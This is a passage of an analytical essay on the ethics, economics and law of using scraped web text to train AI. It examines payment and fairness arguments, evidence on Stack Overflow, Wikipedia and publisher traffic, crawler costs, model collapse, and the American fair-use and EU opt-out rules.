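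The argument applies better to companies that hold data other people supplied. In a later article, *Consumers should own their data*, Jones and Tonetti say that people get Gmail partly in exchange for giving Google exclusive rights to their data, and that this exclusivity inhibits competition. Reddit's archive is a similar case. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for it, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, and the users who wrote the posts receive none of that. If they owned their posts, they could also license them to smaller developers. But Jones and Tonetti favour payment because it spreads data more widely, so their model gives little support to critics who want developers to take less.

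### Fairness without loss

None of this shows that a developer owes anything for a text it has already copied. Philosophers and lawyers have suggested several grounds for payment that might apply even when the author has lost nothing. Two familiar practices help test these grounds. A student learns from library books and later earns a living from what she learned, but few people think she owes each author a fee. Search engines copy pages to build their indexes and sell advertising beside the results, but they have generally not paid for those pages. An argument for charging AI developers probably goes too far if it would also require the student to pay.

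In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that people can come to own unowned things by working on them, without asking anyone, provided that they leave "enough, and as good" for others. His example was a man who takes a long drink from a river and injures nobody, because a whole river remains. Copying by a student, a search engine or an AI developer satisfies this condition, known as the Lockean proviso, even more easily, because it takes nothing away from the original.

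A developer could still break Locke's proviso later. If free public sites for programming advice closed and the same advice was available only from a chatbot with a monthly fee, less would remain in common. The natural remedy would be to keep the sites open, which paying each past contributor might not achieve. Writers who rely on Locke must also accept limits on their own claims. The American legal scholar Wendy Gordon argued in 1993 that the proviso also restricts copyright owners, because a work can become so much a part of a culture that total control over it leaves other people worse off.

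The principle of fair play offers a better answer. H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls developed it in the 1950s and 1960s to explain why people should obey the law. They argued that when people accept burdens in a joint undertaking, those who take the benefits owe a share of the burdens. The principle explains why passengers resent a fare dodger on a half-empty train, even though he takes nobody's seat.

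Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that people cannot create debts by handing out benefits that nobody requested. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day. You have enjoyed listening from your window, and now your turn has come. Nozick thought you owed them nothing. AI developers would struggle to use this defence, since they send crawlers to fetch the text.

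Developers have a better defence: most of the web is not a joint undertaking. A novelist and a restaurant reviewer do not share the work of a common project. Wikipedia is different, because its editors follow common rules and divide the work. Even there, a student who reads without editing breaks no rule, because the editors want people to read for free. They also allow commercial reuse, which weakens any complaint against a developer that follows the licence. A search engine sends Wikipedia new readers, some of whom become editors. A chatbot that answers the question itself may send few, so its developer has a stronger duty to contribute in some other way, such as funding servers, submitting corrections or sharing research. Fair play is therefore a stronger argument for helping to maintain a knowledge commons than for paying royalties to individual editors.

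### Unfair deals and unjust gains

AI companies often give people something in return for their data, such as a free chatbot. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that a deal can exploit someone who gains from it. For example, in an English case from 1903, the master of a tug found a ship in danger and demanded £1,000 "or no rope". The ship's captain agreed and was better off than he would have been without the tug, but the court cut the payment to £200. Similarly, a chatbot's users may benefit from it while the company takes an unfairly large share of what the two sides create together.

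It is hard to decide what share would be fair. Wertheimer suggested the price in a competitive market, where nobody can take advantage of another person's desperation. That works for tugs, but for text it gives almost nothing, because competition pushes the price of a copy down towards the cost of making one. Jones and Tonetti's model had the same problem. Under perfect competition it had no equilibrium with a positive, finite amount of data for sale, so they had to assume a monopoly middleman whose profits are kept at zero by potential competitors.

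Exploitation in Wertheimer's sense also requires a deal, and someone whose blog a crawler copies has not made one. The argument therefore fits platform users better than the writers of scraped pages. It does not apply to the student, who takes no unfair share. It could apply to a search engine, and news publishers have long complained that search companies keep too much of the joint gain.

Courts sometimes make people pay for a gain even when nobody else has lost anything. In the 1920s a Kentucky landowner named Edwards ran tours of the Great Onyx Cave, part of which lay under his neighbour Lee's land. The only entrance was on Edwards's side, so Lee could not have run tours himself. In 1936 the state's highest court still awarded Lee's estate a share of the profits. Lawyers call this restitution for unjust enrichment, and it may be the closest model for charging someone who copies without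 causing loss.

Lee's estate won because Lee owned the rock. Restitution can determine what a trespasser owes, but someone must first establish a trespass. Gordon had warned about this gap in *On Owning Information* (1992) because she thought American judges were creating new intellectual property rights out of a feeling that nobody should reap where another has sown. Yet people do this constantly, as when a café profits from the crowds at the cinema next door and owes the cinema nothing. Gordon accepted that the feeling could justify some claims, but she wanted limits like those already in restitution law.

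The moral argument for paying writers whose work is used to train AI is weak unless they already have a right over that use. A student violates no right by reading a book. A search engine and an AI developer both copy whole pages, so the case for restitution would apply equally to both unless writers have a right over training that they lack over indexing. Whether they have such a right is largely a question of copyright law.

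### Data as labour

Some economists would rather treat data as work. According to Jones and Tonetti, Imanol Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues (2018) and Eric Posner and Glen Weyl (2018) argue that technology firms may underpay people for data because the firms have market power. On this view, a person who corrects a chatbot's mistake has done a small job for the company.

Labour, unlike text, is rival, because an hour spent on one task cannot be spent on another. The argument from labour therefore works well for people who do new work for a developer. It is less convincing for an article from 2012, whose author wrote it for a different purpose and may have earned a salary for it. It also applies to search engines, whose good rankings depend on the pages and links people write. Supporters can accept this, but then they are arguing about the whole internet economy rather than AI in particular.

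It is also hard to set the wage. In Jones and Tonetti's production function, a firm with no data produces nothing, but with η at 0.06, losing 1% of the data reduces output by only about 0.06%. If a firm paid for each piece of data according to how much output would fall without it, the payments would add up to about 6% of output. Any one person's share would be close to zero, because losing that person's data would barely reduce output.

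Factory workers are in a similar position, and they form unions so they can stop work together. Writers could withhold new articles in the same way, but they have much less power over old ones, because developers can use copies already in web archives.

Developers often reply to all these arguments that a model learns from text much as a student does. Critics answer by comparing the student to a fishing rod and the model to a trawler. This comparison is misleading because a trawler empties the sea, while copying leaves the original texts in place. Scale still matters, because a student who learns from translators becomes one more translator, while a single model can compete with all of them at once, and the company that owns it sets the terms on which everyone else may use it. The competition may reduce writers' incomes, but the critics who call data collection colonial are most concerned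 with the company's power.

### Colonialism without conquest

The plainest difficulty with Couldry and Mejias's thesis of data colonialism is that a crawler copies a blog without conquering anyone, and the blogger still has her blog afterward. One of their own examples shows the difference. *Data Grab* (Mejias and Couldry, 2024) describes how the British South Africa Company made war on the Ndebele in 1893. By 1930, European migrants were 5% of the population of what is now Zimbabwe and had received about half of its land. Families could not farm the fields that settlers had taken.

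Segura and Waisbord raised a similar objection, arguing that data collection is not colonial because it does not involve brutal physical violence. They preferred the term "data extractivism". In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, Couldry and Mejias (2021) acknowledge the difference but reply that colonial methods always varied, and that violence partly gave way to law and to supposedly scientific ways of collecting information. For them, the core of colonialism is a claim by a few people to the world's resources, together with a worldview that makes the claim seem reasonable.

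That reply is about violence, but it could also answer the objection about copying. If claiming a resource is what makes something colonial, it does not matter whether the original owner still has it. However, Couldry and Mejias also call the process dispossession, which normally means that someone no longer has the thing. The blogger has lost control over how others use her work, and a royalty would not restore that control.

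The comparison with extractivism also has a geographic problem, because many of the people who wrote the web's text live in rich countries, often the same ones as the developers. When a company in San Francisco trains on a Californian's forum posts, nothing leaves the region, so the case also fails Gudynas's export test for extractivism. Couldry and Mejias accept that data colonialism can happen "potentially anywhere", though they expect it to do most harm where it overlaps with the legacy of historical colonialism. They also describe China as a second centre of power beside the West. In *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”*, Calzati objects, especially over China, that they treat colonialism as having a fixed essence and neglect its material history.

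Another objection is that internet users get free services in return, whereas the colonised got little. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe this as an implicit exchange, in which platforms offer free or subsidised services and acquire rights to data through their terms of service. That is a fair description of a chatbot and its users, but it does not cover a poet who has never used a chatbot but whose poems helped train one. People who contributed nothing also get the same free access, so it is a poor measure of what anyone is owed.

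Mejias and Couldry distrust the exchange itself. They write that colonisers always promised benefits, and that technology companies now offer convenience and connection where missionaries once offered salvation. The advisers of the Ndebele king Lobengula suspected that a colonial company's telegraph wires were meant to tie him up. They were wrong about the method, but the telegraph did prove crucial for coordinating troops during the colonisation of southern Africa. The story shows that a service can be useful without making the exchange fair, but it is not evidence that a free chatbot will do comparable harm.

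Couldry and Mejias can answer each objection separately, but together the answers make their thesis very broad. If colonialism does not require violence, a distant territory or a loss to the owner, it is hard to name any large-scale, for-profit data collection that would not be colonial. With Segura and Waisbord's narrower term, critics can describe who gains and who decides without defending the historical parallel.

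### Viljoen and the limits of paying individuals

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen agrees that data collection can be unjust but thinks most reformers have misunderstood why. She argues that companies mainly want to learn about populations, and that they collect one person's data to make predictions about many others. Her argument concerns data about people, such as their habits and faces, but much of it also applies to creative work.

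Viljoen criticises two common kinds of reform. "Propertarians" want people to own their data and receive money for it. "Dignitarians" see data as an extension of the self and want people to have stronger rights to control it. Both deal with what Viljoen calls the vertical relation, between a person and the company that collects the data, but neglect the horizontal relation, between people who resemble one another.

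In *Legal scholar Salome Viljoen on using data to create the positive conditions*, Viljoen gives Strickler the example of two men, Adam and Ben, who have the same tattoo. Adam uploads a picture of his, and the authorities use it to identify the design as a gang tattoo and then detain Ben. Neither paying Adam nor asking for his consent would help Ben. In the LPE Project's *Data governance for a society of equals*, Viljoen writes that even if she freely agreed to let Google collect her data and it paid her a wage, Google could use what it learned to profile other women, millennials and cat lovers.

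Something similar happens with training data. Suppose a hundred illustrators work in much the same style and five of them license their pictures to a developer for a fee. If those pictures are enough to teach a model the style, the other 95 face the same competition as if they had agreed, and their refusal has protected only their own files. Each illustrator also has little bargaining power, because the developer can learn nearly the same thing from somebody else.

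In an essay for Phenomenal World (2020), Viljoen credits the propertarians with seeing that data relations are deeply unequal. She thinks they go wrong by turning those relations into property or wages, which can themselves be exploitative. She proposes democratic governance instead, in which public institutions weigh the interests of everyone affected by a use of data. These institutions could forbid a harmful use even if every contributor had agreed to it, and permit a valuable one, such as medical research, without giving each person a veto.

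Under Viljoen's proposal, writers could be outvoted. People who use AI far outnumber people who write for a living, and a democratic body might well decide that cheap chatbots matter more than novelists' objections. To have some protection against that vote, novelists would need rights that a majority cannot easily set aside, and those look rather like the property rights that Viljoen considers inadequate.

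## What does run down when human work is scraped?

When a crawler copies a programming forum, the old answers stay in place. But the forum also needs people willing to answer new questions, servers, and a way to pay for them. AI could make any of these scarcer. New text may go unwritten if nobody covers the cost of writing it, even if copying it would be free.

Some losses come from training, as when crawlers overload a server while collecting data. Others come from use, when people read an AI answer and never visit the page behind it. A developer that paid for every page in its training data would still keep readers away from those pages. A charge on training might raise money to compensate page owners, but it would not cover any company that summarises pages it never trained on.

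### Questions and answers

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free. Its posts carry an open licence, and AI developers have used them heavily as training data. The best-known evidence that AI has damaged the site comes from del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*. They compared Stack Overflow with four similar forums whose users had less reason or opportunity to switch to ChatGPT after its release in November 2022. Two were programming sites in Russia and China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. The other two covered mathematics, which the early free version did badly.

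The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at the comparison sites from the change at Stack Overflow, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all five sites equally. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in six months. Relative to the other sites, activity was down 15% on average over that period and 25% by its end. Posts about the most widely used programming languages, where ChatGPT had the most text to learn from, tended to fall the most.

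Experts reduced their posting on Stack Overflow about as much as beginners did, and the votes that posts received hardly changed, so the site lost more than its weakest material. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites other research with a milder interpretation, that routine questions have moved to chatbots and the remaining ones are longer and harder. Both could be true, since votes are a poor measure of difficulty.

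The main rival explanation is that Stack Overflow was already shrinking. Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that its question volume peaked long before generative AI. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives the following counts from the site's public database. The counts exclude deleted questions, which probably makes the early years look smaller than they were.

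| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2019 | 1,755,877 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

Unfriendly moderation probably explains part of the early decline. In one sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% faced obstacles such as being closed, getting no reply or receiving unexplained negative scores. But from 2016 to 2022 the number of questions fell by only about 8% a year. At that rate the site would have received a little over a million questions in 2025, roughly ten times the actual number. Chatbots are the obvious reason for the difference, though a forum's decline also causes further decline, because people stop asking questions when few people are left to answer.

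Other forums have fared better. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice on subjects like law or computer faults with 90 hobby communities, such as knitting. It covered the six months after ChatGPT's release and the same six months a year earlier. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts had not increased enough to hide even the smallest decline that earlier studies had reported for Reddit.

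Ibrahim and Zaki then ran the same comparison at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when the true effect had to be zero. They still found apparent effects as large as those in published studies, because different kinds of community were already changing at different rates. For example, posts to communities for idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, fell by 18.3% after ChatGPT's release, but those communities had already been shrinking by about 18% a year.

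This is a good reason to doubt the exact figure of 25% for Stack Overflow, since del Rio-Chanona and colleagues could not rule out problems specific to that site, but it does not explain why questions there fell by more than 90% between 2022 and 2025. Ibrahim and Zaki's main comparison also ends in May 2023, when few people regularly used chatbots. The difference between the two sites may be partly social. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) also found no decline in Reddit's developer communities, and suggested that people visit such communities for company as well as answers.

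The damage to Stack Overflow comes from programmers using chatbots instead of the site. Training on its archive helped make chatbots good at programming, but a chatbot trained only on licensed manuals and commissioned examples would draw away just as many programmers if its answers were as good. Paying past contributors would not bring the questions back, because most of them never wrote for money.

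Even when a chatbot helps as well as Stack Overflow did, the public loses an answer that any later reader or developer could have used, because the conversation belongs to the company that runs the chatbot. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this could entrench the first successful firms, which learn from their users while rivals have less open data to train on. There are also signs that programmers are retreating from public discussion on GitHub, where they store and discuss code. *Coding Alone?* reports that individual programmers' output has become less closely tied to taking part in public discussion and review.

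### Visits and income

Google now answers many searches with an AI Overview, a summary that usually appears above the links. To measure the effect of these summaries, Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who agreed to install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. The extension removed the summaries for a random group of participants and moved the links up to fill the space.

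About 42% of searches triggered a summary. In those searches, people who saw the summary made 0.38 clicks on ordinary links per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension had hidden it. The researchers first reported this as a 38% fall, then revised it to 39.8% in an article for ProMarket. Both groups searched equally often, so publishers did not recover the lost clicks through extra searches. Clicks on advertisements and people's satisfaction with their searches did not change.

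Google has argued that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. The revised paper found no sign of this, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*. Visitors stayed about as long and left about as often whether or not they had seen a summary. Because the researchers assigned the summaries at random, this is stronger evidence of cause than a before-and-after comparison of traffic. However, the study covers only desktop users of one browser and measures clicks rather than income.

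The effect on Wikipedia looks smaller. Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but not in the European Union until 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this delay to estimate the effect, comparing about half a million English articles with their German versions and running a similar comparison with French. Visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French, or about 100 million visits a month.

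Around 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole effect fell on American readers, their visits from search dropped by 12% to 14%. The current loss is probably larger, because the data end in December 2024 and Google now shows summaries for more searches.

Wikipedia's overall traffic has also fallen. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, cites an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that the site had 1.1 billion fewer monthly visits in 2025 than in 2022. AI is unlikely to be the only cause, as the Foundation blamed social media as well as AI search, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. *The Evolution of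 Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that they only "loosely suggest" a fall in page views after ChatGPT's release.

Wikipedia carries no advertising, so a lost visit costs it no money directly. *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*, from 404 Media, reports Wikipedia's concern that fewer readers will mean fewer volunteers and donors. There is less evidence for this link. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention a study by Lyu and colleagues in which articles that resembled ChatGPT's output lost more readers than others, but the evidence that people also edited them less was weaker.

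Commercial publishers lose income sooner. PPC Land reports that the advertising firm Teads saw page views across its publishers fall by 10% to 15% in the third quarter of 2025, and that higher prices per advertisement did not make up the difference. The German publisher Bauer announced in April 2026 that it would close a digital subsidiary with 160 jobs, and named AI Overviews as one of three causes. Both companies had several problems at once, so these reports show that the losses matter but not how much of them AI caused.

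Some sites gain from AI summaries. Zhang and colleagues, whose work Ibrahim and Zaki describe, found that comments in Reddit communities rose by 12% after Google introduced AI Overviews. These summaries cite Reddit unusually often, and Google pays Reddit for its data. Earlier research on Google News also found that aggregators helped publishers by sending them readers. Whether a site gains or loses may depend mainly on whether people still need to open the page after seeing what the search engine shows them.

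Lost visits are again a harm from use. A search engine can fetch a page when someone searches and summarise it without having trained on it, so a publisher could still lose its readers even under a complete ban on training.

### Server capacity

Servers are a rival resource, because a server that is sending files to a crawler has less capacity for everyone else. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated scraping. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the Foundation's most expensive traffic. Human readers tend to request the same popular pages, which the Foundation keeps on servers near them. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which have to come from a central data centre.

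The load on Wikipedia has stayed high. Crawlers, AI bots and other programs viewed its pages more than 88 billion times in 2025, according to Pew Research Center. It is also hard to tell whether a view comes from a person or a bot. Computing reports that an apparent spike in human readers from Brazil came from bots built to look like people. The Foundation found the 8% fall in real readers only after it had corrected for such bots, and it pays for this work largely out of donations.

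Smaller institutions have less capacity to handle the traffic. In a 2025 survey by the Confederation of Open Access Repositories, whose members store free copies of research papers, more than 90% of the 66 respondents reported aggressive bots, often with slowdowns or outages. Repositories with a bot problem may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower. Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for open-source software, reported in 2024 that a single crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in one month and cost it more than $5,000. When it blocked AI crawlers, its daily traffic for downloaded files fell by about three-quarters.

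The load that crawlers put on hosts' servers is the clearest case of harm from collecting training data, though some of the bots fetch pages for live AI answers and others have nothing to do with AI. Payment is also simplest to work out here. Copying a text has no user cost, but serving it costs the host money, and if the crawler's operator covered that cost, the host would be no worse off. The right price depends on the number and type of requests. A charge on training would not distinguish between a developer that downloads one of Wikipedia's free bulk copies, which costs the Wikimedia Foundation very little, and one that requests every page separately each week, which costs it a lot.

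### Openness

Site owners can respond to scraping by blocking crawlers. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, examined 14,000 web domains that supply three widely used training datasets, including C4, a cleaned version of a Common Crawl archive. Within a year, owners had used robots.txt to put about 5% of C4's text off limits to AI crawlers. Among C4's most important and actively maintained sources, they did so for 28%. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4's text, often in ways that contradicted the same site's robots.txt file.

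Blocking has since become the default for much of the web. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* reports that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about 20% of websites, now blocks AI crawlers that lack permission unless the site's owner decides otherwise, and that more than 88% of leading American news outlets block them. These numbers measure how often owners object. Developers could be losing much less text, since some crawlers ignore the notices and older copies remain in archives. Whether ignoring a notice is unlawful depends on the country.

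Owners have several motives. Some object to training, while others want to cut server costs or gain a stronger position when selling licences. Many feel that crawlers no longer send them readers in return. In June 2025, Cloudflare's chief executive said that ten years earlier Google had crawled about two pages for every visitor it sent, and that it now crawled 18. He put the figure at 1,500 for OpenAI and 60,000 for Anthropic.

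The restrictions also affect people who did not provoke them. A site that blocks Common Crawl keeps its pages from historians and university researchers as well as AI companies. Large developers can buy access or rely on copies they already have, but a new competitor may be unable to do either. X has gone further by barring other companies from training on its users' posts while training its own model, Grok, on those posts and giving the users nothing in return. Jones and Tonetti's model predicts this kind of hoarding when firms own data.

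A payment for training might persuade some owners to reopen their sites, but a publisher mainly worried that AI answers replace visits would need a payment large enough to cover the lost advertising revenue.

### Synthetic work

AI can also crowd human work with imitations. Deezer, a French music-streaming service, reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. Fraudsters typically use bots to play tracks so they can collect royalties from a pool that musicians share.

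Upload counts therefore greatly exaggerate how much of the audience musicians have lost. Deezer also labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, so a service that promoted them might have very different figures. A musician who writes background music for advertisements could lose work even if streaming doesn't change, because the client can generate a tune directly.

In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, Chaimanowong (2026) theorizes how flooding a platform with AI content could harm it even if viewers cannot tell that content from handmade work. Each creator can make one item by hand, at a cost, or generate one for free. The generator makes some types of content more often than viewers want them, so popular types become crowded and niche ones run short. Creators still use it because it is free. In the model, the platform can raise its own profit by paying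 a bonus that makes valuable handmade work worthwhile for creators, without having to detect AI. Chaimanowong does not test this mathematical result on a real platform.

Synthetic text could also spoil the training data for later models. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained a copy on its output, and repeated the process. Errors accumulated and rare material disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this decline model collapse. When they kept 10% of the original human text in each round, performance declined only slightly.

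Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues explained in the same year why keeping old data helps so much. Their simplest example is a model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let *e* be its average error after training on real data alone. Each later generation learns from data that the previous one has labelled, and the error after *n* generations depends on what happens to the older data:

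older data discarded: error = n × e

older data kept: error = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × e

After ten generations, the error is 10*e* if developers discard the old data but about 1.55*e* if they keep it. The error never exceeds 1.65*e* when they keep the old data, however many generations they train, because each new batch is a smaller fraction of the total. Experiments with language and image models gave similar results.

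General model collapse is unlikely because developers have no reason to throw away the human text they already hold, and they filter what they collect. A more realistic problem is that old text goes out of date. An archive from 2022 cannot describe a programming tool released in 2026, so someone still has to write about it. Dilution and model collapse both come from what people do with AI output, and payments for past training data would not reduce how much of it they publish.

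### When lost content is worth paying for

If some sources close and others do not, it makes little sense to pay all of them to stay open. An American law professor proposed a test in 2026 for deciding when developers should pay under a standard licence. It requires three things:

- the content is demonstrably valuable for training;
- its owner would rationally withdraw it without payment;
- the owner and the developers cannot make a deal themselves, because bargaining is too costly or difficult.

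Much of the web does not meet the condition about withdrawal. Universities and governments publish for their own reasons, and people post on Reddit for fun or reputation. *The New York Times* has subscribers and can bargain, as it did when it sold a licence to Amazon. The proposal contrasts the newspaper with Gearspace, a long-running forum for audio engineers. Gearspace is stable for now, but it has few other ways to earn money, and if it shut crawlers out, models could lose specialist knowledge that is hard to replace.

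Suppose a forum costs $100,000 a year to run and its advertising income falls from $110,000 to $80,000. A payment of $20,000 keeps it open, but a forum still earning $110,000 would stay open without it. Officials would therefore base the licence price on the cost of hosting, moderation and basic staff, which they can estimate, instead of trying to work out what each post adds to a model. Owners could refuse the licence and negotiate for more. Paying everyone could even lead owners who would have left their sites open to close them to qualify.

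The proposal's test would wrongly class Stack Overflow contributors' work as safe, because they wrote for reputation or to be helpful. They stopped because the people with questions had gone elsewhere, and a licence fee that kept the servers running would not have changed that. The proposal also does not measure how much worse a model becomes when a forum like Gearspace disappears. Developers can fill some gaps by commissioning new material or, in programming, by letting a model run its code and learn from the errors.

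The proposal is meant to protect the supply of useful text, so it offers nothing to people who would keep writing anyway, however strong the moral case for paying them.

### The scientific commons

Researchers also write a large number of papers, mostly without expecting payment from readers. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026) compares AI companies to the landowners who enclosed England's common fields between about 1600 and 1800. Villagers had grazed animals and gathered firewood there under local rules. Enclosure turned the land into private property, and most of it went to people who were already rich.

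Williams, an astronomer at the Center for Astrophysics in Massachusetts, draws on the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's account of how volunteers and researchers produce a commons of shared knowledge. Such a commons must be protected from defectors, who take its wealth for private gain, and incompetents, whose contributions do more harm than good. Williams calls AI companies "incomparable defectors". They hope for trillions of dollars in revenue, while the people who built the commons get back low billions at most. He adds that paying even modest rates for the work in the training data would cost more than the rest of building a model.

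That last comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the cost of writing something again does not determine the value of one more copy. The word "defector" is also debatable where contributors chose a licence that allows commercial use. Williams argues that something legal may still be unjust, and he expects many Wikipedia contributors to see AI training without consent that way if courts allow it. But he accepts that the existing papers remain where they were, so the comparison with enclosed fields holds only for the private gain and the threat to a way of working.

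He also considers the opposite view, in which AI companies resemble sellers of fertiliser, who profit from farmers but help them grow more. This view is strong in science, where AI has produced many important mathematical results that anyone can read and build on. A researcher who uses a model to check a proof or write code may add far more to the literature than the model took from her earlier papers. Williams objects that most scholars do not work for profit, while the companies selling to them want to make fortunes. The gains are divided unequally, but a farmer can be better off with fertiliser even if its maker becomes very rich.

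His more serious argument is about incompetents. Every shared body of knowledge needs people to check what comes in, and time they spend on one contribution is unavailable for others, just as with server capacity. AI lets anyone produce a plausible paper or software change in minutes, but the volunteers who judge it cannot work faster. Wikipedia has banned nearly all contributions written with language models. On October 1, 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month, after monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years. Williams also cites more than 10,000 untrustworthy biomedical articles from 2025 alone.

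This harm, too, comes from using models, and mostly from users who never trained one. A charge on training could pay for more moderators and editors, but it would not reduce the number of submissions or give unpaid reviewers back the time they spend on them.

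## Who has the right to refuse, or to be paid?

An oil company must ask the state for permission to drill because the state owns the oil, but a scraped web page often has no single owner. Suppose a nurse posts a restaurant review on a commercial site, with a photo she took of her friends. She owns the copyright in the review and the photo. The site controls access to both and sets the terms of use. In countries with data-protection laws, her friends have some say over the photo because it shows their faces. Nobody owns the facts in the review, such as which day the restaurant closes. A crawler copies all of this at once, but the nurse, her friends and the site have different legal grounds for objecting, and none of them has a clear right to payment.

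### Copyright holders

Copyright is the closest equivalent to the state's ownership of ore, because its holder can forbid copying, and training requires copies. Such copying is generally illegal unless an exception covers it, according to a 2025 article on Verfassungsblog, a German legal site, so most lawsuits over training are about exceptions. If an exception applies, the copyright holder usually can't refuse the use or charge for it.

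The person who did the work often doesn't hold the rights to it. Employers usually own what their staff write on the job, and academics commonly transfer their rights to a publisher. In 2024 the publisher Taylor & Francis sold Microsoft access to its books and journals, and some authors complained that nobody had told them.

### Fair use in the United States

In the United States, copying needs no permission if it is a fair use. Judges decide this case by case, looking at the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original.

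Two federal judges in California applied this test to language models in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup ruled separately on the training and on how Anthropic had obtained the books, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. He held that training was fair use, as was scanning printed books the company had bought, but that downloading millions of pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not. He compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many rival books. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their work, so he did not rule on that issue. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

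Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but he rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because one person with a model can produce countless competing works. He thought these could flood the market, which would make training without permission unlawful in many cases. The 13 authors lost because they offered almost no evidence of such harm. He dismissed their claim to lost licence fees as circular, since every fair use deprives the copyright holder of a possible fee. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out that both judges ruled only on the evidence before them, so other authors can still sue with better evidence.

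Under Chhabria's reasoning, the legality of training depends partly on what people later do with the model, and most of the harm to writers comes from that later use. But his reasoning gives writers no way to refuse in advance, so they have to wait for the harm and then prove it in court.

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld a judgment against Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up (Law360, *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*). Ross had developed a search tool with material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court found 2,243 headnotes original enough for copyright and held that using them to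 train a competitor to Westlaw was not fair use.

Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the reasoning also threatens chatbot developers. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross's tool competed with Westlaw for the same customers, and it is harder to show that a general chatbot takes buyers from a particular novel. The decision also doesn't bind courts in California, where Alsup and Chhabria sit.

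### The European opt-out

EU law lets rights holders refuse in advance. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis that generates information), unless the rights holder has reserved that right. A developer then needs a licence to mine the work. Research organisations have a separate exception for scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out of it.

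For works online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Hannes Snellman's *Text and Data Mining for AI Training*, a law firm's guide, lists metadata and a website's terms as ways to do this, but courts have disagreed about whether plain English is enough. Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code* contrasts a Hamburg ruling that treated the reservation as a declaration for people with an Amsterdam ruling that treated it as a signal for machines. The Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that plain English might be enough, since software can now interpret it. In December 2025, the appeal court held that a photo agency's plain-English terms had not been machine-readable in 2021, when the copying took place.

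Most rights holders have not reserved their rights in the required form. REVERA's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works* notes that few sites use the signal designed for this, which leaves developers free to presume they may train on the rest. Under prior informed consent, by contrast, a company that asks the Malaysian authorities for access to a plant and hears nothing back has no permit.

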